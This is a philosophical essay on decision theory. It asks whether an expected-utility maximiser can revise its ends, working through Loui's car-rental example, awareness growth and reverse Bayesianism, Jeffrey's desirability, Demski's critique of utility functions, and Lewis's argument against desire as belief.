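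## Considerations missing from the model when renting a car

Loui gives an example in which a choice changes because the first calculation left something out. A university teacher at San Francisco airport can rent either an Alfa or an economy car, which has a utility of 2 for him. The Alfa is more fun but expensive, and there is a 0.4 chance that his department will reimburse him. Considering only expense and driving pleasure, he gives the Alfa a utility of 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't.

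EU(Alfa) = 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · (−1) = 3.4
EU(economy car) = 2

He should rent the Alfa. Then he thinks about the chairman of his department, who will be unhappy about the Alfa whoever pays for it. That lowers the two utilities to 8 and −4.

EU(Alfa) = 0.4 · 8 + 0.6 · (−4) = 0.8

The economy car is still worth 2, so he should now rent it. A further consideration has overturned a reasonable argument, as happened several times with the traveller to Zurich. But she changed her plans because she received new information, whereas the renter has received none.

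### A larger model instead of new evidence

The renter changes his mind because he begins to count the chairman's reaction, which his first model left out. Conditionalisation plays no part in this change. The chance of reimbursement is 0.4 in both calculations, and he hasn't heard that the chairman is angry, or angrier than he expected.

In a slightly different story, conditionalisation would account for the defeasibility. Suppose the renter considers the chairman's reaction from the start and thinks there is an even chance that he will mind, whether or not the department pays. The figures for a chairman who doesn't mind are illustrative.

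| | Department pays | Department doesn't pay | Expected utility of the Alfa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman minds | 8 | −4 | 0.8 |
| Chairman doesn't mind | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Reaction unknown | 10 | −1 | 3.4 |

If a colleague phones to say that the chairman minds, the renter conditionalises on this and the Alfa's value falls from 3.4 to 0.8. The numbers match Loui's, but here the 10 was already an average over the chairman's possible reactions. In the original story, the renter reached 10 by considering only the expense and the driving. Loui says that such a valuation need bear no relation to one that assigns probabilities to what it omits.

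Savage called a decision model that leaves out distinctions a *small world*. According to Loui, Savage worried briefly about whether adding detail to such a model could change the choice. He settled on an ideal in which it can't, because any consideration that is not explicit in the model is already implicit in its numbers. If the two models agree on probabilities, this is guaranteed when the utility of each coarse outcome is the average of the finer outcomes it contains:

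U(o) = Σ P(oᵢ given o) · U(oᵢ), summed over the finer outcomes oᵢ within o.

The renter in the table meets this condition, since 10 is the average of 8 and 12, and −1 is the average of −4 and 2, so spelling out the chairman's possible reactions leaves the Alfa's expected utility at 3.4. Loui's renter does not meet the condition. It makes sense as a description of a perfectly thorough agent, but nobody can use it to check a small model in advance, because calculating the right-hand side requires building the larger model.

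Loui illustrates the problem with an imaginary phone call from the airport to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Raiffa asks for all the relevant distinctions among states, all the effects of events and all the available courses of action. The caller protests that he has no time and may be paying for the call, so Raiffa tells him to keep to the important ones. If asked how important they must be, Raiffa could tell the caller to first model the expected utility of omitting various considerations, or to start with whatever comes to mind and refine the model later. Loui thinks that Bayesians would like only the first answer to be legitimate, but that only the second makes sense. The first could also lead to a regress, because a model of what to omit will itself omit things. Loui calls the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem", and answers that at some level one has to take one's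 chances.

### Calculations that defeat other calculations

As an alternative to Savage's ideal, Loui treats each expected-utility calculation as a defeasible argument for an act. A calculation with a different model is another argument, and may support a different act. At the airport, the calculation that includes the chairman defeats the earlier one because it covers everything the earlier one did and more. Logics of defeasible reasoning often have a similar rule, under which the more specific of two conflicting arguments defeats the other.

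The utilities inside a calculation are defeasible too. Loui proposes that two features together contribute, by default, the sum of their separate contributions. If smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, the default for both is −70, but someone who knows that the combination is worth −60 should use that figure instead. The chairman's displeasure also needs separate treatment, because it lowers the renter's utility by 2 if the department pays and by 3 if it doesn't.

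A defeated argument can be restored without adding anything to it. Suppose one calculation favours an act worth 3 over an act worth 1. A second calculation includes another act, worth 5, and so defeats the first. A third includes a drawback that reduces the new act's value to 2. The act worth 3 is then best again, although nobody has found anything new in its favour. Further thought can be enough to restore the argument here, whereas the argument for the trip to Zurich was restored by new evidence from the laboratory's phone call.

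Preferring more inclusive models doesn't always settle which calculation to follow. If one calculation includes the chairman's displeasure and another includes the admiration of the renter's friends, neither contains the other, and the conflict lasts until the renter builds a model with both. A more inclusive model may also lead to a worse decision. If the renter has misjudged the chairman, who in fact loves Italian cars, the cruder calculation would have led to the better choice. But the renter can't know that at the time, and it would be strange to ignore the chairman's reaction because an estimate of it might be wrong. Loui describes his proposal as incomplete, and he has no general way to weigh qualitative reasons against numerical ones.

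A critic might say that such an agent is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Loui grants that this is hypothetically possible, since an agent could commit to one act when further deliberation would have recommended another, and taking both might guarantee a loss. Following the philosopher Henry Kyburg, he replies that this is harmless because nobody who had committed to the first act would also take the second.

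That reply covers acts performed together, but the renter could also lose by switching. Before he thinks of the chairman, he would give up as much as 1.4 to exchange a reserved economy car for the Alfa. Afterwards he would give up as much as 1.2 to change back, leaving him with the car he started with and up to 2.6 worse off. The traveller to Zurich could lose money in the same way, by cancelling a flight after the positive test and rebooking it after the phone call, so the loss doesn't show that the renter is irrational. To exploit him reliably, someone would need to know in advance that he would think of the chairman, and would be profiting from knowing more than he does.

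### Probabilities for new possibilities

Loui lets a larger model defeat a smaller one but doesn't say how the old probabilities should constrain the new ones. Economists and philosophers have studied this question as a problem of *awareness growth*, which means coming to consider a possibility, option or outcome that was absent from one's model. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two forms. Someone deciding whether to go to the cinema believes that the film will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If she realises that the language could be easy or difficult, she *refines* her possibilities by dividing them. If she realises that the film could be a drama, she *expands* them by adding one that she had wrongly excluded.

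The renter's thought about the chairman is a refinement, because it divides both the case where the department pays and the case where it doesn't by how the chairman reacts. It would be an expansion if the renter had assumed that the department would either pay his claim or refuse it, and then realised that it might instead refer the claim to the university's auditors.

The best-known rule for such cases comes from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2013. They define a state as an assignment of a consequence to every available act, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states, and a third consequence raises the number to nine. Their theory covers the discovery of new consequences, new acts and new links between the two. Their example of a link involves French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds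 in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors didn't know that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever were breeding in the water.

The rule is that the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P(A) / P(B), for any old possibilities A and B with probabilities above zero.

If the renter gives the auditors a probability of 0.1, payment and refusal split the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions, so payment falls from 0.4 to 0.36 and refusal from 0.6 to 0.54. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because conditionalisation would undo the change. If he learned that the auditors wouldn't be involved, he would divide both figures by 0.9 and return to 0.4 and 0.6.

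Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. One is that discovering a new consequence doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles among the old ones. Another is that it doesn't change her preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. Her new utility function therefore agrees with her old one on every old consequence.

Richard Bradley defends a similar rule in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) because he thinks a change of belief should be conservative. In a passage that Steele and Stefánsson quote, he requires the agent's new probabilities for the old possibilities, given the old domain, to equal her former unconditional probabilities. For the renter, the new probability of payment given that the claim doesn't go to the auditors is 0.36/0.9, or 0.4, as the rule requires. When awareness grows only by refinement, the old domain still covers everything,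 so the old probabilities should not change.

Loui's original example fits this rule, since the chance of reimbursement remains 0.4 when the model includes the chairman. The choice still reverses because the utilities change, so a rule for extending probabilities can't fully explain even the simplest case.

Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality requires the ratios to stay the same. In one of their counterexamples, a man's partner has told him she will be working late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to him. Suppose he first gave an affair a probability of 0.9 and an innocent close friendship 0.1, and now gives the party a probability of 0.5. If there is a party, the pair are just close friends.

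P_new(affair) = 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45
P_new(close friends) = 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55

The ratio has reasonably changed from 9:1 to 9:11. These illustrative figures still satisfy Bradley's condition, because the probability of an affair given no party is still 0.9. The simpler rule about ratios fails because "close friends" is true in some of the old possibilities and also in the new one. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could ever violate Bradley's condition when her possibilities expand.

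They think refinement can make both versions fail. Suppose the filmgoer gives thrillers and comedies equal probability, and then realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she considers the cinema's owner simple-minded. If she gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and thinks that 70% of the easy films and 30% of the difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.62. Similarly, it might occur to the renter at the airport that an unhappy chairman would block his claim, and then he should lower the 0.4.

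A defender of the rule can object that the filmgoer should have expected a thriller, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of what she needed for the inference but lacked the idea that connects it. Another defence is that she changes her beliefs in two steps, first adding the new distinction without changing any probability ratios, then revising her probabilities in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing prompts the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but argues that we need a theory of how awareness itself changes before we can state any rule for extending beliefs.

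### The missing probability and utility

Suppose reverse Bayesianism is correct and the renter follows it exactly. Let δ be the probability he gives to the auditors and u the utility of renting the Alfa if they get involved. On his original utilities of 10 and −1, which ignore the chairman:

EU(Alfa) = (1 − δ) · 3.4 + δ · u

The rule keeps the Alfa's value given the old possibilities at 3.4, but it doesn't supply δ or u. Suppose the economy car is worth 2 whatever happens. If δ is 0.1, the Alfa is better as long as u is above −10.6. With an embarrassing interview worth −5, the Alfa would still be better, at 2.56, but losing his job, worth −50, would reduce its value to −1.94. If δ is only 0.02, the Alfa is better even with the risk of losing his job, at about 2.33.

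Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify an agent's initial probabilities either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows how to determine more of the new probabilities by assuming that the consequences of different acts are statistically independent. This may be reasonable for groundwater contamination from fracking and explosions from imported gas, but not for two ways of contracting HIV, since the risk of each depends on how common the virus is. Even then, the method needs the probabilities of the newly discovered results as inputs.

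The comparison with starting probabilities is fair, but it does not support the updating reply, which explains a change of mind as the effect of evidence on probabilities the agent already had. Here the deciding figure is itself like a starting probability, and the agent has to supply it in the middle of her deliberation, before she can conditionalise.

The fixed-end objection has a similar problem with u. Its proponent says that the agent's utility function stays constant while its beliefs change, but the renter had not assigned any utility to an audit. He has to extend the function, and doing so is not choosing a means to something he already ranked. The proponent can answer that extending a function is not revising it. Karni and Vierø's result supports her, since on their assumptions the discovery leaves every existing utility unchanged. But then "its end never changes" means only that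 the utility function never changes where it was already defined.

How much that concedes depends on what determines u. The renter may be able to work out what he would lose from an audit in money, time and reputation, all of which he already valued. If so, his existing concerns determine u, and he has learnt something about how they apply. If the new outcome is unlike anything he has valued, those concerns may not determine u. An artificial agent faces the same difficulty when its objective has to be restated in new concepts.

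### A state called "something else"

A defender of the updating reply may say that a sensible agent never takes her list of states to be complete. She can add a *catch-all* state, "something else", and give it a probability and a utility. Thinking of the auditors would then mean learning more about a state already on her list. The traveller to Zurich did something similar when she included causes she had never considered in her 0.05 chance of failing to get in. That worked because all those causes led to an outcome she had already valued. The renter needs a state that covers unknown outcomes as well as unknown causes.

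Agents do sometimes reason in this way. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policymaker considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She might prefer going ahead in every contingency she can describe and still decide against it, because she fears the ones she can't. This is consistent with maximising expected utility, provided the catch-all has a high enough probability and a low enough utility. In Karni and Vierø's (2016) formal model of agents who anticipate discoveries, even consequences that nobody can yet imagine have a utility. The probability could come from experience, and Steele and Stefánsson report that the economists Grant and Quiggin base it on how limited the agent's awareness has proved in the past.

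A catch-all makes the agent more cautious, but it doesn't turn the discovery into conditionalisation. Suppose the renter gives "something else" a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 0. The Alfa's expected utility is then 0.9 · 3.4 = 3.06, and he rents it. If he then thinks of the auditors and gives them 0.06 of that 0.1 and a utility of −30, leaving the rest unchanged, the Alfa's expected utility falls to 3.06 − 1.8 = 1.26, and the economy car is better. Nothing in his earlier numbers implied the 0.06 or the −30. To meet the averaging condition, he would have needed to value "something else" at −18 before he had thought of the auditors, and he had no particular reason to do so.

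He could perhaps treat his own thought as evidence. If he had probabilities for how often he thinks of serious drawbacks and how serious they tend to be, he could conditionalise on "I have just thought of a drawback to which I assign probability 0.06 and utility −30". This is the most promising version of the reply, and it would explain why an agent who keeps being unpleasantly surprised should become more careful. But the evidence would then include the two figures, which something other than conditionalisation would have produced.

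The extra state doesn't help with the chairman either, because he could be displeased whether the department pays or refuses. Steele and Stefánsson allow for a smaller catch-all within a state, which works if the agent can describe some of the ways that state could come about. We could then infer what she expects from the ways she can't describe by comparing her preferences given the ways she can with her preferences given the whole state. The method fails if she suspects that some property she can't name divides every state, because no fully described state then remains to compare with the others.

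Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all for everything she has missed. She would have to grasp all the possibilities and subtract the ones she knows. An outside theorist can add such a state to the model and say that she implicitly gives it a probability of zero. But that doesn't describe how she sees her decision, and conditionalisation can never raise a probability from zero. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent always leaves room for the unknown. Steele and Stefánsson want a theory that also applies to agents who don't know that they are unaware of anything, as may well be true of the renter.

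### Plans that nobody can optimise

Pollock, the philosopher who named rebutting and undercutting defeaters, argues in *Against Optimality* that searching for a best plan is a mistake. He thinks that searching through all possible plans is hopeless for an agent such as a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet, and that outside toy problems there is no well-defined best plan.

His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose delivery to office 1 is worth 5, delivery to office 2 is worth 4, and recharging the battery is worth another 3. Delivering to office 1 is better than delivering to office 2, but delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 7, which is better than only delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still, at 8. For nearly any plan, one can make a better plan by adding a useful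 but unrelated errand to one of its rivals. If the robot may adopt a plan only when no competitor is better, it might never adopt one.

The rover also can't avoid this by planning everything at once. It may discover that sand of a certain colour is loose and powdery, which rules out routes that were acceptable yesterday. Since it can't redo all its planning after each discovery, Pollock concludes that it must make many small plans with limited aims. An agent like this has to adopt plans that seem good given what it has considered so far, and be ready to drop them when it finds a problem or a better alternative. Its plans are defeasible even when its earlier reasoning contained no mistake.

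A Bayesian can reply, as with Thomason's diner, that this concerns computation and not the standard of correctness. The office robot example doesn't refute this. Adding errands reverses the ranking only because one plan includes recharging and the other leaves the rest of the afternoon unspecified. If each plan has to cover the whole afternoon, the robot compares "office 1 and recharge" with "office 2 and recharge", and office 1 ranks higher. However, the standard now applies to complete plans, whose outcomes include everything that matters to the agent. Savage's ideal presupposed a model that large, and no real agent has one.

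The same reply has some force against Loui's example. The renter already knew his chairman and presumably cared about his good opinion, so a more attentive renter with the same beliefs and desires would have started with 8 and −4. On this view, the first calculation was a slip, and expected utility was the right standard throughout. Steele and Stefánsson count both such absent-mindedness and a lack of the necessary concepts as limited awareness, and they see no sharp line between the two. But the reply is much weaker when people lack the concepts. When Iceland's first hydropower plant opened in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson assume that the decision-makers were unaware of one of the best reasons for preferring hydropower, its smaller effect on the climate. More time to calculate would not have helped them, because their probabilities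 and utilities did not cover a changing climate.

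## Dropping a planned medical career after learning more about it

Hume observes in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that he may want a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". He sees no tension between this and his claim, made shortly before, that reason is the slave of the passions. He thinks a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief about whether something exists or whether a means will work, and even then, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable. The passion yields without resistance once someone corrects the belief.

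Hume, who is most often cited for the view that reason cannot set our ends, also held that we can lose a desire by learning something. His example was the desire for a piece of fruit, but much larger ends may depend on beliefs in the same way.

### A week on the ward

A student has planned for years to become a doctor. For her, being a doctor has a utility of 10 if she enjoys the work and −6 if she doesn't. Another career, which she is sure she would enjoy, has a utility of 2. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she would enjoy medicine.

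EU(medicine) = 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · (−6) = 5.2
EU(other career) = 2

Then she spends a week on a hospital ward and hates it. Beforehand, she put the probability of hating it at 0.09 if medicine would suit her and 0.49 if it wouldn't.

P(bad week) = 0.7 · 0.09 + 0.3 · 0.49 = 0.21
P_new(enjoy) = 0.063 / 0.21 = 0.3
EU_new(medicine) = 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · (−6) = −1.2

Medicine is the better choice only if her chance of enjoying it is above one half, so she gives it up. This is a bigger change than cancelling a flight, because she had organised other goals around medicine. She wanted a good mark in chemistry and a place at medical school only for the sake of becoming a doctor, so both lose their value when she gives up that plan. Hume similarly says that he wills means in general only because he supposes they will bring about what he wants, so he becomes indifferent to them when he finds that they won't.

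She has given up an end, because she wanted to be a doctor, provided that she liked it. Medicine wasn't only a means to enjoyable work, since she is sure she would enjoy the other career, yet it is worth only 2 to her, while enjoying medicine is worth 10. Becoming a doctor is also part of the outcome worth 10, so it isn't a means to that outcome in the way an umbrella is a means to staying dry.

The student even had a reason to test her end. She gave a bad week a probability of 0.21, and it would move her from a career worth −1.2 to one worth 2, a gain of 3.2. A good week would leave her plan unchanged. The week was therefore worth 0.21 · 3.2, or about 0.67, to her in advance, and she should have been willing to give up that much to find out whether her plan was a mistake.

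### What evidence can change

Expected utility usually applies to acts, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision*, gave a value to every proposition, including propositions that describe ends. He called this value *desirability*, and it measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes it as a weighted average over possible worlds, which are propositions so specific that they leave nothing open. With U(w) for the utility of a world:

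Des(A) = Σ U(w) · P(w given A), summed over every world w.

Suppose the agent conditionalises on B, and the utilities of worlds stay the same. Her new probability for w given A is her old probability for w given both A and B, so:

Des_B(A) = Σ U(w) · P(w given A and B) = Des(A and B).

The new value of A is therefore the value that "A and B" already had. Before her week on the ward, the student assigned a value of 5.2 to becoming a doctor and −1.2 to the combination of a bad week and becoming a doctor. Once the bad week happens, the value of becoming a doctor is −1.2.

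If A is a single world w that is compatible with B, the sum has only one term, and A's value is U(w) both before and after conditionalising on B. Conditionalisation can therefore change the value of any proposition that leaves open something the agent cares about, but not the utility of a fully described outcome. Because a proposition's value is an average, it always lies between the utilities of the worst and best outcomes the proposition allows. No evidence about enjoyment could make becoming a doctor worth more than 10 or less than −6 to the student.

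Those two figures can also change, because "being a doctor who enjoys the work" is not a full description. Suppose the 10 is an average of 12 for working near her family and 4 for working far away, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If she learns that no hospital near her family is hiring, being a doctor who enjoys the work is worth only 4. The 12 and the 4 may be averages too, and so on until the description covers everything that matters to her.

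The derivation shows that the student can give up medicine without any change in their basic values. It can't show that a person's basic values never change, because it assumes that the utilities of worlds stay the same.

Learning something can shift utilities on Jeffrey's scale, because he set the value of a tautology, a proposition that is bound to be true, at zero, on the grounds that it is never news. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, with utilities of 1 and −1, and the agent learns that the second is actual. That world is still worth −1 on the old scale, but it is now worth 0 on Jeffrey's, because she is certain of it. Schwarz compares choosing between the two scales to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Moving the zero doesn't change what she should choose.

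So the updating reply is right about ordinary ends. Most things people call their goals, such as marrying someone, buying a house or winning an election, leave much open, and a maximiser can drop any of them for the kind of reason the student had for dropping medicine. (She had at least considered that she might dislike the work, unlike the car renter, who had not thought of his chairman.) The claim that a maximiser can revise its means but never its end is false if "end" has its everyday meaning.

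The fixed-end objection can still be put in terms of complete outcomes. A second student might enjoy her week on the ward and be surer than ever that medicine would suit her, but come to think that enjoying her work matters very little. She now assigns a utility of 1 to being a doctor who enjoys the work. Conditionalisation can't produce this change if she has learnt nothing about what the outcome contains. Whether reasoning can change what someone wants for its own sake is a separate question, which the first student's example doesn't help to answer.

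### Values without complete outcomes

Nobody has ever considered a fully described outcome, so the objection may be about values that exist only in the theory. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) argues that an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need such values. He criticises a view he calls *reductive utility*, on which worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, preferences come from a function that gives each world a number, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

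Demski's alternative uses axioms due to Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. They start from events that an agent can think about and combine with "and", "or" and "not". The axioms assume that every event can be divided further, so no event is a world, which would be an event that describes everything. The agent gives values directly to events instead of calculating them from a bottom level. For her values to be coherent, the value of an event must equal the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

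He illustrates the difference with a button that an agent can push on any day. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from a complete history of the world, because a history in which nobody ever pushes the button looks, for any finite number of days, just like one in which somebody pushes it later. But the agent only needs a probability. Suppose she gives 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day, and so on. The probability that she will ever push it falls to 1/3 after one day without a push, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three, and the expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3, −6 and −7.8. (A sensible agent would of course push the button at once.)

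A critical review published with the post points out that this depends on convenient probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on the day that corresponds to the step at which the program halts. The probability that the button ever goes down is then Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute, so the expectation is no easier to compute than the utility function was. The reviewer also asks what language the agent uses to describe events, and how she revises their values when she learns something. Demski later conceded that he had combined several separate points into a false dichotomy, and that computability was only one of them.

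He was criticising a certain picture of utility, not trying to show that ends are revisable. Still, his proposal seems to remove the fixed element that the fixed-end objection relies on, although it removes less than it appears to if the agent conditionalises. The equation Des_B(A) = Des(A and B) makes no reference to worlds, and it implies that learning B never changes the value of a proposition that already includes B. The student valued "I become a doctor after a bad week" at −1.2 both before and after the week. Without worlds, every proposition leaves something open, so even this value could change when she learns more, but the new value will be one that she already gave to a more detailed proposition. Her original assignment of values to all propositions stays fixed, and it settles in advance how she will respond to anything she might learn.

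Demski prefers a looser rule based on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent may revise her expectations however she likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit her with a Dutch book. The student could lower the value of becoming a doctor after a bad week just by thinking about it. But she should avoid changes she can predict. If she could foresee on Monday that she would value medicine less on Friday whatever happened in between, someone could profit by trading with her on both days. Her original figures pass this test. A good week would have raised the value of medicine to about 6.9, so the value she could expect after the week was 0.21 · (−1.2) + 0.79 · 6.9, or about 5.2, the same as before it.

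This rule keeps only coherence fixed, and coherence is not an end. Keeping our values coherent doesn't settle what we want, just as keeping our beliefs consistent doesn't settle what we believe. So the rules have not simply taken over the utility function's role of fixing our ends. But coherence gives the student very little guidance. She and a friend with the same values could revise them in opposite directions after the same week, and both could remain coherent. The rule permits changes of value without explaining what would make one change better than another, which is what philosophers who think we can reason about ends wanted explained.

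Demski describes utility in this setting as an uncertain variable that the agent forms expectations about. If that variable's definition never changes, the agent is revising her estimates of a fixed quantity, and a proponent of the fixed-end objection can say that this quantity is her end.

### Lewis against desire as belief

Goodness is an obvious candidate for such a quantity. If a rational agent desired things to the extent that she believed them good, evidence about what is good would change her desires, and conditionalisation would revise her ends after all.

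David Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (1988) starts with a case that seems to favour this idea. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasant, fair-minded colleague. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane against all your inclinations, because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for him to get the job. An anti-Humean says that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague and feel no such enthusiasm about hiring the best candidate, but you still want to do it.

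He then tries to refute a precise version of the anti-Humean view, called *desire as belief*. Let Å (read "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good, and measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that for every proposition A, and whatever probabilities a rational agent has:

Des(A) = P(Å).

In a simplified argument from 1996, Lewis combines this with *invariance*, the claim that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is:

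Des_A(A) = Des(A).

Invariance follows from the earlier result if B is the same proposition as A, since "A and A" is just A. The thesis must also hold after the agent has learnt A, when her probability for Å is P(Å given A). It follows that:

P(Å given A) = Des_A(A) = Des(A) = P(Å).

So A and Å must be probabilistically independent. The trouble is that they can't stay independent through every change of belief. Suppose the student's probabilities are as follows:

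| | Becoming a doctor would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She will become a doctor | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| She will not become a doctor | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her probability that becoming a doctor would be good is 0.6, both unconditionally and given that she becomes one. An adviser she trusts then tells her that she will become a doctor, or that it would be good if she did, or both. This rules out the bottom right-hand cell, leaving a total probability of 0.8. Her probability that it would be good rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, but given that she becomes a doctor it is still 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Desire as belief therefore sets her desire at 0.75. If she then learns that she will become a doctor, desire as belief lowers her desire to 0.6, but invariance requires it to stay at 0.75. So an agent who keeps to both principles can't conditionalise on what the adviser tells her.

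The original 1988 proof is harder. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it uses a more general updating rule, also due to Jeffrey, for experiences that shift some probabilities without making anything certain. The probability of Å changes linearly with the size of the shift. The desirability of A changes as one linear function divided by another, because it is an average over the worlds in A and the probability of A may also change. Except in trivial cases, the probability of Å and the desirability of A therefore can't remain equal.

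### Replies to Lewis

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue that Invariance, a premise of Lewis's argument, is false. On Jeffrey's scale a tautology always has the same value, and as we become certain of a proposition, its value approaches that of the tautology. For example, someone who is almost sure of surviving the day is not very excited to hear that she will. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also claims that Lewis's argument depends on a false assumption, one that Lewis's own principles can refute.

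This doesn't make ends any more revisable since, as Stefánsson and Bradley say, the ranking of worlds need not change when the numbers do. It also creates a new difficulty for desire as belief. If everything the agent learns ends up equally desirable, she must end up equally confident that each of these things is good. On learning that she will have a medical career, the student would have to be as confident that it is good as she would be that a car crash is good if she learned that she will have one. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this by denying that propositions about goodness keep the same content when the agent's beliefs change.

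Hájek and Pettit had already suggested something similar. Lewis's argument assumes that Å is the same proposition whatever the agent believes, but some theories of ethics deny this. If "medicine is good" means "I approve of medicine", it expresses different propositions for different speakers, and perhaps for the same speaker at different times. Å can then change with the agent's probabilities in whatever way keeps the equation true. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy to be worth celebrating. Hájek and Pettit answer that it still succeeds.

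They also consider the standard objection that people who disagree about what is good would only be reporting different attitudes. They reply that we assume other people's minds work much like ours, so a difference in attitudes suggests that one of us has made a mistake, which gives us something to discuss. That seems a reasonable defence of the theory of ethics. But if "good" means "what I approve of", the student's belief that medicine is good is about an attitude she already has, so it can hardly explain how she came to have it. Hájek and Pettit have a more substantial version, in which the right act is the one that maximises the goodness the agent expects. Beliefs about what is right then change with the evidence, but in the same way that the value of medicine changed after the week on the ward.

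Desire as belief has a simpler problem, which doesn't depend on updating. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain that saving Bob would be. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. If our probability that saving Ann would be good is 0.95, our probability that saving both would be good would have to be about 1.9, which is impossible. The problem arises because being sure that something is good is different from thinking that it is very good. Byrne and Hájek, among others, have considered the thesis in causal decision theory, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, but Stefánsson and Bradley show that the example works there too.

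Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows for this difference. He proposes that a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects good from it. Let G_g be the proposition that the world is good to degree g. Then:

Des(A) = Σ g · P(G_g given A), summed over every degree g.

This is Jeffrey's formula with the worlds grouped by how good they are. It uses probabilities given A, which don't change when the agent learns A, so it doesn't require A to be independent of anything. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it, and that neither needs to accept desire as belief. They would still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Nissan-Rozen (2015) argues in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that Broome's thesis has a problem similar to the one Lewis raised for desire as belief, since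 it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

If the anti-Humean is right about goodness, a maximiser can do more than the first student did. Suppose a student is unsure whether enjoyment or usefulness makes a career good. She thinks that being a doctor who enjoys the work but helps few people is good to degree 10 on the enjoyment view and to degree 2 on the usefulness view. At even odds, this outcome is worth 6 to her. If a philosophy seminar raises her probability for the usefulness view to 0.9, its value falls to 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8. She has learnt nothing new about hospitals or about herself, and the value would fall even if the outcome were described in full factual detail. This looks very much like what the second student did when she decided that enjoying her work mattered little.

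*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) gives a model with this structure. Each world in the model pairs a complete set of non-evaluative facts with a complete set of facts about value. If the agent treats the two as probabilistically independent, learning non-evaluative facts never affects her opinions about value, and desire as belief is consistent with invariance for non-evaluative propositions. The adviser's information caused trouble because it mixed the two kinds of fact. Bradley and List agree with Lewis that desire as belief and invariance can't both hold if what is true is correlated with what is desirable, but they see no reason to insist on invariance in that case.

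Independence creates a problem, however. If the proposition that medicine is good is purely evaluative, a week on a ward can't change its probability, so by desire as belief it can't change the student's desire to be a doctor either. Likewise, Hume would still want his fruit after learning that it tasted bad. In a footnote, Bradley and List say that the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete factual descriptions. That version fits the students well, because evidence about hospitals changes the value of becoming a doctor by changing the probabilities of its possible outcomes, and evidence about value changes how much each outcome is worth.

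Bradley and List go further and suggest that even complete worlds may change in value. Athletes who are good at the high jump but poor at sprinting will prefer worlds in which the standard for judging a decathlon favours jumpers. If they learn that they are going to sprint well, they may prefer the opposite. But this example shows a change in the value of a standard, which leaves open how the athletes will perform. Once a world includes both the standard and the performances, the athletes have no reason to value it differently after learning how they will sprint.

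The agent who learns about value therefore still has a fixed concern for whatever is good. In an example that Stefánsson and Bradley quote, Lewis considers a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He says he has to value this case highly because its description includes the hypothesis that pain is good, although he gives that hypothesis almost no probability. Someone who would recoil from that world even if pain were good doesn't fit the model, because she cares about people not suffering and not just about whatever turns out to be good. The model doesn't fit Caligula either, if he cares only about his own pleasure.

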